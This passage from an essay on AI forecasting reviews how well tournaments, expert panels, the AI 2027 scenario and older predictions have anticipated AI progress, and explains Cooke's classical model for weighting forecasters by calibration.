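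The experts' advantage depends on which questions are counted. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected more of technology in general, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI questions are more relevant to a forecast of TAI, but four questions are too few to rule out this explanation.

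Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the XPT's organizers used reciprocal scoring for questions that won't resolve for decades. This method typically rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. That gives them a reason to take a distant question seriously, but forecasters who share a mistake can all score well. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", defined as passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test among other criteria, was 2060. The AI experts' median was 2046, though only nine of them answered.

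The superforecasters had good short-range records but still contradicted themselves in forecasts over longer periods. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, so at least some of them must have given incoherent answers.

### The expert panel's first results

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which produces resolved questions much faster than a single tournament does. No full accuracy report exists yet, but Todd, a member, has compared some of the panel's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026.

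AI again did better than most members expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% in 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was higher than most, at 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026.

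The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But 60% over fifteen years is only about 6% a year, so the experts probably thought such an early solution very unlikely. A forecaster can therefore score well on a question with a distant deadline despite being badly wrong about the timing.

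The panel did better on the economy. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Forecasting TAI requires predicting how quickly capabilities change the economy, as well as the capabilities themselves. The panel would seem far too conservative if it were judged by capabilities alone.

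People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between late November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the median predictions were close to the results. Respondents underestimated the score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, by about 20 points, and overestimated the score on a software engineering test, expecting 88% when AI scored 81%.

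Forecasters can remain too cautious even after learning that earlier forecasts were too cautious. A 2023 post co-written by Kelsey Piper had already found that language models surprised both machine learning researchers and superforecasters in 2022 and 2023. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts that the blog's author made that January. By early March, the forecast for time horizons already looked clearly too conservative.

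### Trends against intuition

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. This is the best evidence that forecasters should trust trends over their own judgement. Epoch AI also attributes part of the Cybench error to people not extending trends. The Forecasting Research Institute points out, though, that many of the tournament questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which are easy to predict with a simple rule.

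However, forecasters who extrapolate a trend still have to choose which one. In late April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what it would be by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months gives almost the same result. Its estimate for the period since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, gives 5.8 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

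If the panel members extended a trend at all, their mistake was to pick the slower one. Todd, who predicted six hours, says his earlier forecasts were often halfway between the slow trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster one would last. The rule "follow the trend" would not have settled which trend he should follow, but it would still have been useful because it would have ruled out an answer of two hours.

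### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* included many predictions with dates, so its writers can compare the real pace of progress with the scenario's. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026, the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
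| Annualized revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | Reached by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leading company can protect itself against major criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Probably not |

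The group's largest numerical error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI.

Grading forecasts also takes judgement. The group got the 65% by averaging by category, because seven of the 15 predictions are about computation and it didn't want these to dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph that the group had drawn incorrectly and shared, so the same measurement can count as slightly faster or much slower than predicted. A reader also complained that some qualitative predictions were too vague to grade, such as the claim that models would receive "frequent" updates.

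The group uses the result to make forecasts. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, AC arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his August forecast one month earlier because of this. The method is simple and transparent, but it assumes the scenario is right apart from its pace. The first eighteen months tested predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but barely tested how much AI research would speed up once AI did all the coding, and the dates for superintelligence depend mostly on that speedup.

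### A forecast made by intuition

The best-known success for intuition is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story he wrote in August 2021 that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He calls it almost entirely intuitive. More than a year before ChatGPT, he anticipated models that reason in written steps, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million.

Some of Kokotajlo's predictions were also clearly wrong. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero was already playing at a strong human level in late 2022. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which has not happened on anything like the scale he described. In early 2025, Jonny Spicer reviewed the claims for 2022 to 2024 in a LessWrong post and judged roughly half of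 them fully right.

Getting half right is impressive for such specific claims. But it is hard to credit this to intuition rather than trends, because Kokotajlo had spent years studying how language models improve with scale, and those trends had shaped his intuitions. The story also provides little evidence about the accuracy of his date for TAI. It stops in 2026, partly because he found the later years too hard to write.

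### Old predictions, and the ones people remember

The long-range record is much worse. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed. Katja Grace later found that an error in this comparison had made the groups look more alike than they were.

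In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would have human-level intelligence by 2010. He later moved his forecast for robots that reason like people to around 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been steadier. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that it would. That date now looks far more reasonable than it did to most people then. But Kurzweil made many other dated predictions. Armstrong had volunteers grade the ones for 2019, and they judged more than half to be plainly false.

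Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025 and gave 2028 as the average of his distribution. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. Minimal AGI is AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can.

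Legg seems to have held the same view for fifteen years, but he has become much more confident in it. He described his 2011 forecast as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long right tail. Under that distribution, with his mode and average, AI that hadn't arrived by the end of 2026 would have only about a 13% chance of arriving in 2027. The rise from 13% to 65% must come mostly from what he has learned since, or from a less demanding definition of what counts. His early date deserves some credit, but it can't be the main basis for his present confidence.

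Selection also makes old forecasts look better than they were, because people rarely quote the failures, such as the forecasters who confidently named 1990. If a thousand people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one will get all ten right and may become famous for it. The eight Oxford researchers who wrote down their dates in 2017 had medians from 2024 to 2079, so almost any outcome would have made one of them look wise. The best protection is to choose whom to follow before the results are in, as the tournament and the panel do. Many separate predictions from one person also help, because luck rarely lasts through all of them. For this reason, *What 2026 Looks Like* is better evidence of skill than a single good date, although many of its claims depend on each other.

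### Giving more weight to better forecasters

If some people forecast better than others, an average could give the better forecasters more weight. The most established method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Researchers have applied it to nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions, among other things. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for a set of seed questions, which ask for quantities that the organizers know or soon will. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.

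The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit those percentages at least this badly by chance. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges. The basic formula is

weight = calibration × informativeness,

and an expert whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff gets no weight at all.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. One true answer falls below the first expert's 5th percentile, four fall between the 5th percentile and the median, and five fall between the median and the 95th percentile, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. The second expert gives much narrower ranges. Three true answers fall below them, three fall above, and two fall on each side of the median within them, which gives a score of about 0.002. Even if the second expert's answers are three times as informative, the first gets more than a hundred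 times the weight, so narrow ranges help only experts who are already well calibrated.

Most experts do badly on this test. In 33 studies from 2006 onward, Abigail Colson and Cooke found that more than two thirds of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. When they set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted forecast did better than a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. In an earlier test by Robert Clemen, it did better in only nine of 14. So weighting probably helps, but a plain average is a strong alternative.

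Organizers could easily start using the classical model for AI, since benchmarks, revenue and time horizons supply new seed questions every few months. But the calibration score treats the questions as independent. If a single breakthrough raises ten benchmark scores at once, an expert who missed six of them may have made only one mistake. And when AI advances faster than nearly everyone forecast, the model tends to give more weight to experts who always expect rapid progress, whether or not they would notice a slowdown. Seed questions from several years and several kinds of technology would help, although the climate results show that a forecaster's errors on AI can run in the same direction as their errors on other topics or in the opposite direction.

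### From next year to the 2040s

All these methods assume that people who forecast well over a year or two also forecast well over decades. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about the distant future, so picking the accurate ones wouldn't have changed the forecast much. This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions, because nobody knows the long-range answers yet.

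Forecasting skill does help with events several months away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That advantage of about eight months is very weak evidence that skill would help with forecasts for 2045.

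AI systems may make some of this easier to study. In September 2026 one won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition among hundreds of people and programs. A developer can give such a system only the information available on a past date, then change its instructions and run it again, which is impossible with a person who remembers what happened. But according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the questions that have resolved on one leading test are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less ordinary questions.

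The tournament's next large batch of answers is due in 2030. On one question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. If he does, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1, and both groups' forecasts for the following decades will be almost as hard to judge as they are now.
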